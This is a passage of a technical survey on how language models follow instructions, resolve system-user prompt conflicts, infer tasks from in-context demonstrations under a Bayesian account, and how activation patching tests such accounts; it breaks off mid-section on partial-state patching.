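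Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) give more weight to interference. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, they found that tension between instructions is an important reason why models follow instructions less well as prompts grow to ten instructions. For example, a 50-word limit and a request for ten examples are each easy alone but hard to satisfy together. This may not contradict Vasileva's results, because Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations before testing. At 12 constraints, the screening rejected about 98% of all combinations.

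Kutomanov (*Instruction Capacity*, 2026) tried to make instructions as uniform and independent as possible. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit was 18 or 19. So even with uniform rules, the number the model could follow depended on how often they applied.

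### When the developer and the user disagree

Chatbots usually receive instructions from two sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, and the user writes messages. Developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence if the two conflict.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models system prompts and user requests that conflicted over harmless matters of format. For example, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. When given only one of the instructions, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When given both, they followed the system prompt between 9.6% (Qwen) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. On the simpler prompts, GPT-4o followed the system prompt 64% of the time when it stressed that its instruction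 must always be followed.

These numbers alone don't show how much the system prompt matters, because a model may tend to give short answers or write in lowercase anyway. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by swapping which instruction went in the system prompt and which in the user's message, and by also testing both instructions in the user's message. They tested eight open-weight models on 41 conflicts about format, style and language. All the models followed single instructions at least 94% of the time, but when the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

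Gemma-4-31B was 45 percentage points more likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt than the same instruction in the control. Llama-3.1-8B was 29 points less likely to follow the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference, which makes sense because its prompt format has no separate place for a system prompt and adds the text to the user's message.

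The newer Gemma models show that a model can learn to give the system prompt priority, and the larger versions did so more strongly. In the 2026 version of their paper, Geng and colleagues report that presenting instructions with appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the division between system and user prompts did.

### Noticing, holding and carrying out a task

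A model that doesn't follow an instruction may have failed to detect it, lost track of it, or been unable to carry it out. These failures often look the same in the model's output.

Sometimes the response does indicate why the model didn't follow an instruction. In Arize's test, GPT-5.5 occasionally replied that a coherent report with 4,000 required words wasn't practical, so it had clearly noticed the instructions. A 48-word response to a prompt that required exactly 50 words also suggests that the model noticed the limit, but it might have lost count or remembered the limit only roughly.

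Changing the prompt can help to narrow down why models fail to follow an instruction. Kutomanov describes experiments by Mittal in which models had to follow format instructions while doing increasingly hard tasks. The models followed the instructions less often as the tasks got harder, but repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90% or more, so they were evidently able to comply. The repetition may have restored information the models had lost, or it may have given the instruction more weight relative to the main task.

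A model's failure to mention a conflict between instructions is weak evidence that it overlooked the conflict. In the main setup of Geng and colleagues, models mentioned the conflict in 0.1% to 20% of responses. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, and found signs of conflicts between system and user instructions in the model's early layers. The model still often failed to prioritise the system instructions.

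An inability to follow the system prompt doesn't explain Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the user either. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added a fixed vector to the model's residual stream while it responded to four of the conflicts. This raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, although the share hardly changed in two of the eight arrangements of those conflicts.

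When a model miscounts, its internal states can still contain some information about the true count. Dai and Fan trained simple readouts to estimate the count from the internal states of six open-weight models. In rows slightly too long for the model to count, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true number of items, though less steeply than for shorter rows, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

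## The Bayesian account of task inference and the small models trained to test it

The formula that Xiong and colleagues use to separate a model's choice of task from its answer belongs to an older theory, in which the task is a hidden variable and the prompt is evidence about it.

### The task as a hidden variable

Suppose that every text has one underlying task. A predictor that doesn't know the task has to average over the possibilities, as in that formula, and weight each task by P(task | prompt). Bayes' rule gives this weight:

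P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

The prior, P(task), is how common the task is in general. The likelihood, P(prompt | task), is how probable the prompt would be if that were the task. The posterior is their product, rescaled to sum to one over all tasks. For example, "England: London" is far more likely if the task is to name capitals than if it is to name continents, so it moves nearly all of the posterior to capitals. If the demonstrations are independent given the task, each one multiplies the odds between two tasks by its own factor.

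*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why a network trained only to predict text might learn to infer a task from its prompt. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The model can use the same ability to infer that a nationality should come next in a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was".

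Such a prompt is a strange document, because biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can still find the right task, as long as each demonstration provides enough evidence to outweigh the misleading effect of the jumps. For every wrong task, this must hold:

sum over the tokens of a demonstration of KL(right task ‖ wrong task) > error from the jumps

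The weight of each wrong task relative to the right one then shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations also help, because both the inputs and the answers carry evidence about the task.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that this text included the task, and that all the demonstrations come from one task. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

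Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text. Five hidden Markov models generated the text, each serving as one task. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, showed this pattern, and the LSTMs were more accurate.

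In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one process, when that text contained random transitions between tokens, and when the prompts came from five processes absent from the training text. These networks could therefore recognise a task they had been trained on but could not learn a new one from a prompt.

### What the account predicts for a mixed prompt

The prediction depends on the model's prior over how prompts are generated. In the following illustration, which does not come from any of the papers, a prompt has 12 demonstrations of task A and 8 of task B, the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, and each demonstration clearly fits only one task.

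Assume first that one task governs the whole prompt, and that each demonstration strays to the other task with probability 0.1, perhaps by mistake. Then

odds for A = (0.9^12 × 0.1^8) / (0.9^8 × 0.1^12) = 9^4 = 6,561 to 1

The predictor should be almost certain that the task is A, but its next answer should follow A with a probability of only about 0.9, because that answer can also deviate from A.

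Now assume instead that the writer redraws the task for every demonstration, choosing A with an unknown probability, and that all values of this probability are equally likely beforehand. The next answer should then follow A with probability

(12 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 13/22 ≈ 0.59

Both answers apply Bayes' rule correctly. Only the difference between the two counts matters when there is a single task, but the proportions matter when the task is redrawn.

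| Demonstrations of A and B | Probability of A if one task governs the prompt | Probability of A if the task is redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 and 9 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

When a prompt contains equal numbers of examples of each task, both assumptions predict an even split. Xiong and colleagues gave large models prompts with 20 examples of each task, so those prompts can't distinguish between the assumptions. They also trained small models and tested them on uneven mixtures, which can distinguish between the two.

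Researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million weights from scratch on eight tasks. Each task was to copy the character at one fixed position in a string of eight. Every training prompt demonstrated only one task. They then tested the model on prompts that mixed demonstrations of "copy the second character" and "copy the sixth character" in varying proportions. The model's output probabilities roughly followed the proportions, with about 0.5 for each task's answer when the mixture was even. A second model, trained on tasks that each add a fixed number from 0 to 9, behaved similarly when prompts mixed demonstrations of "add 2" and "add 6".

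This is a problem for the simple account. Each training prompt used only one task, so a predictor that had learned this should switch sharply from one task to the other as the proportion of examples from each passes one half. The models instead behaved more as if the task were redrawn for each example, which never happened in training.

Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule makes no prediction for a mixed prompt. In training, all the demonstrations in a prompt followed the same task, so a mixed prompt has zero probability under every task, and applying the rule means dividing zero by zero. The Bayesian account describes what a model should do with prompts like those in its training data. The model's response to a mixed prompt depends on how the network happens to generalise.

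Assuming that each demonstration is weak evidence does not fix the simple account, because the predictor would then be too unsure when the demonstrations all agree. With a straying probability of 0.45 instead of 0.1, the odds for A in the example would fall to about 2.2 to 1. But the predictor would be only 73% sure of the task after five demonstrations that all agreed, even though a single demonstration is enough to identify the position in the copying tasks.

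### A network built by hand

To show that a transformer can weight tasks by their share of the demonstrations, Xiong and colleagues worked out possible parameters for one with seven layers and one attention head per task in each layer.

The network first marks which tokens in the prompt are answers. For each task, it then computes the right answer to every demonstration and measures how far this is from the answer given. A threshold turns a distance near zero into a 1 and a large distance into a 0. An attention head averages these values, which gives the share of the demonstrations that fit task i:

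p_i = (demonstrations that fit task i) / (all demonstrations)

Finally, the network performs every task on the query and adds up the results, weighting each by roughly p_i. The proof uses the weight 1 / (1 + e^(1 − 2p_i)), which is close to p_i only near one half. For shares of 0.6 and 0.4 it gives 0.55 and 0.45, but a task that fits none of the demonstrations would get 0.27. Xiong and colleagues note that a network could do this multiplication more accurately.

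Counting matches and applying Bayes' rule can give different results when some demonstrations are ambiguous. Suppose that ten number lists fit both "take the first number" and "take the even number", and one more fits only "take the first number". Under Bayes' rule, only the last list changes the odds. If one task governs the whole prompt and each demonstration departs from it with probability 0.1, the odds for "first" are 9 to 1. The hand-built network would give "first" a share of 11/11 and "even" a share of 10/11, which are nearly equal. Prompts like these could help show which method a trained model is closer to.

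The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. It also builds every task into the network in advance, with its own heads, so it doesn't explain how a model acquires tasks. The trained GPT-2 models' outputs are consistent with averaging over demonstrations, but outputs alone can't show that the models work this way.

### Task weights inside small transformers

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the posterior inside small transformers. They used three kinds of data, and in each a single hidden task governs the whole sequence:

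- Each task is a loaded six-sided die, and the sequence is a series of rolls.
- Each task is a set of six regression weights. The sequence alternates between six input numbers and their weighted sum, with some noise.
- Each task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving between six states, and the sequence lists the states visited.

The researchers trained a separate model for each kind of data, and in the main tests each model was trained on three tasks. Because they knew the tasks, they could calculate the exact posterior at every point in a sequence and compare it with the model's residual stream.

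They define the task vector of task k, written θ_k, as the average residual stream vector in long sequences from task k, minus the average over all the tasks. They then tested four properties, each stronger than the one before:

1. In long sequences, the residual stream vector depends only on the task and the current token.
2. The task and the token make separate contributions that simply add up.
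3. In shorter sequences, the task's contribution is a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.
4. These weights are the posterior probabilities of the tasks.

With all four, the vector h at position t is approximately

h_t ≈ μ_t + sum over tasks k of P(task k | sequence so far) × θ_k + ν

where μ_t is the average vector at that position and ν is the contribution of the current token. If the rolls so far give three dice posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the task's contribution is 0.7θ_1 + 0.2θ_2 + 0.1θ_3. The three task vectors form the corners of a triangle. As evidence for one task accumulates, this contribution moves towards that task's corner.

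The first property held well. Across the reported layers, the task and the current token left at most 2.5% of the variance unexplained in the dice model, 7.1% in the Markov model and 8.4% in the regression model at the end of the sequences. The second and third properties held in most layers but not in the last two layers of the Markov model, where a weighted average of task vectors explained only 60% and 52% of the variance. This is not surprising, because the next state depends jointly on the task and the current state, so the model has to combine them before predicting it.

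The fitted weights closely followed the exact posterior in all three models. To test whether the models use these weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the task's contribution at each position with a weighted average, using randomly drawn weights. They measured how far the model's output was from the prediction that those weights imply. For the dice, the KL divergence fell from 0.11 without the intervention to 0.03 with it, and for the Markov chains it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. In the regression model, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

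Another control kept the changes within the plane of the triangle but assigned the weights to the wrong corners. The divergence was then 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the right corners. The result therefore depends on which point in the plane the state moves to, not just on moving it within the plane.

In these models, a single blended state can represent several tasks separately. Each point in a triangle corresponds to exactly one set of three weights, so the blend preserves the probability of every task. With four tasks in the same plane, different sets of weights can give the same point, and the blend would no longer preserve those probabilities. The weights express uncertainty about which single task produced a sequence, since no training sequence mixed tasks.

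### Recognising a known task and learning a new one

A task absent from training requires more than a weighted average of known tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two Bayesian predictors that differ only in their priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in training, while the generalising predictor's prior covers the whole range of tasks from which those tasks came.

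If a die shows a six on 8 of 20 rolls, the memorising predictor works out which of the known dice it is likely to be, then uses the probabilities of those dice. The generalising predictor estimates the probability of a six directly from the rolls. If every set of face probabilities is equally likely beforehand, its estimate is (8 + 1) / (20 + 6), or about 0.35.

The same network can move between such strategies during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared small transformers, trained on Markov chains, with four predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise. One predictor of each kind used only the frequency of single states, and the other used the frequency of pairs of neighbouring states. The transformers trained in distinct stages, and their loss levelled off near the loss of one predictor or another.

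Yan and colleagues found that memorising and generalising strategies can exist in one model. In their experiments, three major tasks supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the rest. As the number of minor tasks grew, the models' predictions shifted from those of a memorising strategy to those of a generalising one.

The change seems to come from the scarcity of data for each minor task rather than a lack of room to memorise so many tasks. Keeping the amount of data per minor task constant removed the change over the range tested, while making the models up to 16 times wider only delayed it. This fits the explanation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that training trades a strategy's accuracy against its complexity, since memorising a task that rarely appears adds complexity for little gain.

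Yan and colleagues then looked at where the models represent new tasks. Three task vectors span only a plane, but a six-sided die has five probabilities that can vary freely, so the points in the plane cannot describe all possible dice. They proved more generally that if new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the known task vectors span, a model that predicts them accurately must represent some of them outside that space.

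In the trained models, the states for new tasks ended up nearly at right angles to the space spanned by the major tasks' vectors. That alone is weak evidence, because random directions in 128 dimensions are usually nearly at right angles to a given plane. However, these states started out largely inside that space and moved out of it during training.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. Yan and colleagues removed either the space spanned by the major tasks' vectors or a few directions at right angles to it, and measured what percentage of the context's benefit each removal destroyed. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100% the model does worse than it would without context.

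| Data | Major tasks' space removed: loss on major tasks | Same removal: loss on new tasks | Other directions removed: loss on major tasks | Same removal: loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions had an effect of at most 3%. The "other directions" came from optimising on held-out data from the minor tasks, so the drop in performance on new tasks after removing them is less surprising, and less informative, than the fact that the major tasks hardly suffered. The intervention subtracted more than the full component along these directions, so it partly reversed that component rather than just deleting it. The directions carried statistics of the context that a generalising predictor needs, such as how often each face of the die had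 come up.

### Where the geometry breaks down

In the dice, regression and Markov data, once the task is known, the right prediction depends only on the current token. To test a case without this property, Yan and colleagues trained a model on a bracket language. Each task is a balanced string of 20 brackets, such as one that opens and closes ten pairs in turn. The brackets appear in order, scattered among random digits, so the model may have to relate a bracket to one much earlier in the sequence.

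Even the first of the four properties failed in this model. Where brackets had to match over long distances, the task and the last three brackets left almost all of the variance in the residual stream unexplained. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. The model therefore tracked the whole bracket history, and a fixed vector for each task could not describe its state.

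The four properties still held for Markov chains in which the next state depended on up to ten previous states, provided that the analysis took those states into account, so a moderate amount of memory does not explain the failure. Natural language has much longer dependencies, and Yan and colleagues leave open which kinds of natural text allow a compact summary of the task.

### Signs of the same pattern in pretrained models

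Researchers can't calculate the exact posterior for a large pretrained model, because they don't know how common each task was in its training text. They can still check whether the model's states and answers change as the Bayesian account predicts.

Yan and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 12 simple word tasks, such as translating from English to French and giving antonyms. They made unfamiliar versions of the tasks by unnaturally changing the input word or the answer. On familiar tasks, the models' states moved towards the correct task vector as demonstrations accumulated, but on the unfamiliar versions the states stayed nearly at right angles to the space of the familiar tasks' vectors. The task vectors explained familiar tasks best in the middle layers, except in Gemma-3-4B.

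Yan and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. With no statements, the fitted weight of each persona was one third, and with 128 statements, the weight of the correct persona was 0.95. These results resemble those from the small models, but Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the pretrained models, so the results don't show that these models use the weights.

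The persona data came from an earlier study that did intervene, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked chat models whether they would say various statements. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The researchers also steered the models by adding a vector to an internal state. The vector was the difference between the average states for two contrasting sets of prompts.

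In their account, examples provide evidence for the persona and steering changes its prior. The log odds of an answer that matches the persona are then

log odds = b + γN^(1 − α) + am

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average answers. The formula predicts that as N grows, the probability of a matching answer rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. It also predicts that steering towards the persona reduces the number of examples needed to reach a given probability.

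Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

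The good fit supports exact Bayesian inference less strongly than it may seem to. If the examples were independent evidence, the log odds would rise in proportion to N, and α would be zero. The researchers added α because models' predictions are known to improve more slowly than that. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 examples would count only twice as much as 25. The results show that the effects of context and steering add together in log odds, which other accounts could also predict.

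These experiments also didn't test the formula on mixed prompts, because all the examples matched the target persona. In the formula's derivation, the evidence against a persona depends on the number of answers that don't match it, so with mixed examples the difference between the counts of matching and non-matching answers would matter, as it does when one task governs the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also note that they considered only two alternatives at a time, that the pattern broke down under very strong steering, and that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

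### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, argue that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their argument concerns exchangeable data, which is data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips.

Suppose that a Bayesian predictor has seen 50 flips. It could predict flip 51 directly, or it could invent 24 more flips from its own predictions and then predict flip 75. The invented flips contain no new information, so on average the two predictions should agree:

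P(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads | first n flips)

Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. They tested it with coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4.

When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models fell outside that range more often when they generated 100 flips. In the main test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian prediction in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient descriptions.

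Some of the failures on long sequences could come from small errors that accumulate. A model that makes an error on 1% of flips has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem, and because of it they limited sequence length and made their tests robust to outliers.

A more basic reply is that a Bayesian predictor has the martingale property only if it treats the data as exchangeable. A model trained on ordinary text should not be expected to do so, because the order of a text usually matters and lists of numbers often contain trends. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the ideal predictor does not treat the demonstrations as exchangeable, because it learned from connected documents. Rearranging the same four demonstrations also changed the accuracy of their small transformers by 10 to 40 percentage points. The tests by Falck and colleagues therefore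 count only against Bayesian inference that treats order as irrelevant. Failing these tests is still a practical problem in settings such as a clinical trial, where the order of the patients really is irrelevant.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much this costs them. They measure the cost as the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's prediction. Averaged over different orders of the same data, it splits into two parts:

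average cost of one order = cost of the prediction averaged over orders + cost of sensitivity to order

The second part is zero only if order makes no difference. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the total was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For comparison, even a perfect prediction of a fair coin has a loss of 1 bit per flip. The models' predictions were mixed with 1% of a uniform distribution to keep probabilities near zero from dominating the score.

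With 256 observations, however, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same prediction as Bayes' rule. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a good average score is not enough to show Bayesian behaviour. A better test uses few observations, where the methods differ. Simple frequency counting gives an outcome that has not yet occurred a probability of zero, while a Bayesian predictor gives it some probability. Chlon and colleagues found that the Qwen models also gave such outcomes some probability, and that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple frequencies, especially with few observations.

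## How an intervention tests an account of a model's tasks

The states that Yan and colleagues found in pretrained models fit the Bayesian account, but finding out whether the models use these states requires an intervention.

### From an account to a prediction

The first step is to draw the account as a causal diagram, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The simplest diagram for a prompt with demonstrations is

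demonstrations → task → answer ← query

If an internal state really plays the role of "task" here, replacing it with the state from a run on another task should give that other task's answer to the same query. The full test goes as follows:

1. Choose the internal state that the account identifies with the task.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the task.
3. Work out what the model should answer after a swap.
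4. Use activation patching to copy the state from one prompt's run into the other's.
5. Repeat with controls, such as a random vector of the same length or a state from a third task.

The second step requires care because prompts for different tasks usually differ in other ways too. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, avoid this problem almost entirely. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a five-letter string. A copy-first prompt might contain "kqzbn:k", "fhdsi:f" and two more demonstrations, followed by the query "jaegm:", whose answer is "j". The matching copy-last prompt uses the same strings but labels each demonstration with its last letter, giving "kqzbn:n" and "fhdsi:i", and the answer to the query becomes "m". The two prompts differ only in the four demonstration labels, which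 indicate the task.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) give design rules for prompts that pair a text with a question about it. Every question must make sense for every text, so that the experimenter can combine one prompt's question with another's text. The questions about a text must also have different one-token answers, so that the experimenter can tell from the next token which question the model answered. A third rule allows only one correct answer per prompt, which makes the analysis easier but excludes prompts that set two tasks.

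### The main interventions

Activation patching can go in two directions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and an altered version of it "corrupted". Denoising copies a state from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a state from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the original state was necessary.

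To measure the result, experimenters often use the correct answer's margin, its lead in logits over the rival answer. Suppose the margin is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one, and 2.5 on the corrupted one after denoising. Then

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect on the margin, and 1 means it fully restored the clean margin. Values below 0 or above 1 are possible.

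Ablation can test a component on a single prompt. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zeros or, better, with its average over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation is less specific than patching between prompts that differ only in the task, which changes only what depends on the task. If the model stops answering "Tokyo" when a head is ablated, the head may have carried the task, the country, or just the fact that the prompt is a list of pairs.

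Patching a component normally affects everything that comes after it. Path patching limits the change to one route, for example from head A to the output but not through head B. It can therefore distinguish a head that acts on the answer directly from one that acts only through another head.

Activation addition, which Bigelow and colleagues used for steering, adds a vector to a state instead of replacing it. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) made such a vector by subtracting the average state under the instruction to read one fact from the average under the instruction to read another. They averaged only over prompts where both instructions have the same answer, so the difference should represent the task and not the answer. Experimenters also add function vectors, each of which is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads.

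Restoration tests how such an edit affects the output. Mohapatra and Bassett left their edit in place and reset the output of one later head to its value in the unedited run. If this restores the original answer, the edit acted partly through that head. As a control, they also changed the head's output by the same amount, but with the entries of the change shuffled or their signs flipped.

### Three accounts of a prompt with two live tasks

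Suppose a prompt mixes demonstrations of capitals and continents. The model could handle them in at least three ways:

- **Early choice:** it settles on one task in the early layers and computes only that answer.
- **Blended state:** it forms a single task state that reflects how strongly the prompt supports each task, then uses this state to look up the answers.
- **Late merging:** it computes both answers separately, whatever the mix, and weights them near the end.

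A roughly even split between "Tokyo" and "Asia" in the unpatched output would rule out early choice. But a lopsided split fits all three accounts, because a blend or a late weighting can also favor one answer.

The following experiment, which is not from any of the papers, would tell them apart. The donor prompt has 15 demonstrations of capitals and 5 of continents, followed by the query "Japan". The recipient prompt has the proportions reversed and the query "Kenya". Without intervention, the model favours "Tokyo" over "Asia" in the donor run and "Africa" over "Nairobi" in the recipient run. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last position from the donor run into the recipient run, one layer at a time.

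| Layer patched | Early choice | Blended state | Late merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nairobi | Mostly Africa (no change) | Mostly Africa (no change) |
| Middle | Nairobi | Mostly Nairobi, some Africa | Mostly Asia, some Tokyo |
| Late | Tokyo | Mostly Tokyo, some Asia | Mostly Tokyo, some Asia |

The middle layers are the most informative. Under early choice or a blended state, the donor's state at that point contains a task but no answer yet, so the model applies the donor's task or blend to Kenya. Under late merging, the state already contains both answers for Japan but not their weights. The recipient's demonstrations then set the weights, which favour the continent. A late patch produces the donor's output under all three accounts, so it can't distinguish between them.

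"Early" means a few layers in, after the model has supposedly chosen a task. Before the first layer, the last position holds only the colon, so a patch there should change nothing under any account.

This sweep resembles one that Variengien and Winsor ran on single-task prompts in the model Pythia-2.8b. Patching before layer 13 did not change the model's output. Patching at layers 15 and 16 made the model answer the donor's question from the recipient's text, and patching after layer 27 made it give the donor's own answer. They also ran the model on a natural prompt that combined the donor's question with the recipient's text. The later components behaved much as they did in the patched run, which suggests that the patch had not forced the model into an unusual way of answering.

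The two-task version could still fail in several ways. If the task and the country reach the last position in the same layer, the output will jump straight from "Africa" to "Tokyo" without the middle stage. The task may also be represented at positions other than the last. In the small networks of Bruijns and colleagues, patching the queries in the second attention layer, which determine where each position attends, recovered nothing, but patching the keys, which determine how much attention a position receives, recovered a great deal. An experimenter who patched only the last position might have missed this effect and concluded that the network chose its task late.

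Patching only the components that supply capitals might produce "Tokyo" alongside "Africa". That would show that separate components supply the two answers, but it wouldn't show when the model weights the tasks, because a blended state could also feed separate components.

### What probes and the logit lens leave open

A probe could test whether a state contains the proportions of the two tasks, and the logit lens could show whether "Asia" is a likely output of a middle layer even when the model finally answers "Tokyo". Both methods take little compute and help researchers decide which layers to patch. But they only read the states, so they can't show whether later layers use the information.

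*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which a language model is given an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but connects to nothing afterwards. A probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron, although the model would behave identically without it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a similar case in a real model, where a probe could read the moral framing of a prompt from the model's states, but that information had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

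A failed probe is weak evidence too. Bruijns and colleagues trained some networks on an equal mix of their two copying tasks throughout. The networks that learned both tasks had to distinguish between them, but a linear probe at the final colon could not reliably identify the task. The information may have been at other positions or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

The logit lens can also miss information, because it detects only what is already in the format of the output layer. A state that represents "name the continent" may not make "Asia" likely until a later layer combines it with "Japan". So if only "Tokyo" appears in the middle layers, the model may have dropped the continent task, or it may not have looked up the continent yet.

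### Necessary, sufficient and backup components

Noising a component (corrupting it in a clean run) and denoising it (restoring it in a corrupted run) can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If the answer needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it.

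Bruijns and colleagues studied networks that saw mostly copy-last prompts early in training. Replacing the output of the second attention layer with its average left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%, so the layer was not necessary for the task. But patching clean keys and values (the content that attention copies) into the same layer fully recovered copy-last, so they were sufficient.

Recovery percentages also can't be read as shares of a total, because those from different patches can add up to more than 100%. In these networks, patching the keys alone recovered 39% of copy-last accuracy, and patching the input to the second feed-forward block recovered 89%. Both figures varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of 34 and 24 points.

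Some components become active only when another one fails. McGrath and others named this the Hydra effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, later components in that study made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the margin would lower the margin by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda found such repair across model sizes and families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), but the repair was imperfect, so ablation usually still had a small visible effect. An experimenter can reveal a hidden contribution by ablating the backups as well, or by denoising, which works well when either of two components is enough on its own.

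### Choosing a measure

A partial effect may not show up in accuracy, as in Wang's test with redefined words. In the example with a recovery of 0.75, the correct answer is already ahead, so the patch would count as a full recovery if we measured only accuracy.

Equal changes in logits can produce very different changes in probability. When a model chooses between two answers, raising the correct answer's logit by 2 relative to the wrong one increases its probability from 50% to 88%, but only from 99% to 99.9%. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring effects by the logit difference and note that probability can miss components that work against the correct answer.

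The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model until it favours neither answer, the margin rises from −2 to 0. The formula then gives a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch restored nothing. Checking each answer's logit separately would reveal this. For a prompt with two competing tasks, the margin between "Tokyo" and "Asia" is zero both when the model gives each answer half the probability and when it gives them equally low probabilities, so the experimenter should report both probabilities.

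### Unnatural states and misleading directions

A patched run can contain combinations of states that never occur naturally. Grant and others found this with many kinds of intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). They call the divergence from natural states harmless when it doesn't affect what the experiment is meant to show, and pernicious when it triggers behaviour that the network would not otherwise produce.

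The library *reward-lens* (2026) flags suspicious patches by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state lies from the average relative to the natural spread of states. Its default threshold of 2 seems too low for long vectors, because the typical distance of a natural state grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a state with 100 dimensions and a bell-shaped distribution, it is about 10. A better threshold would be based on the distances of held-out natural states.

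Patching only part of a state creates a subtler problem, which Makelov and others describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

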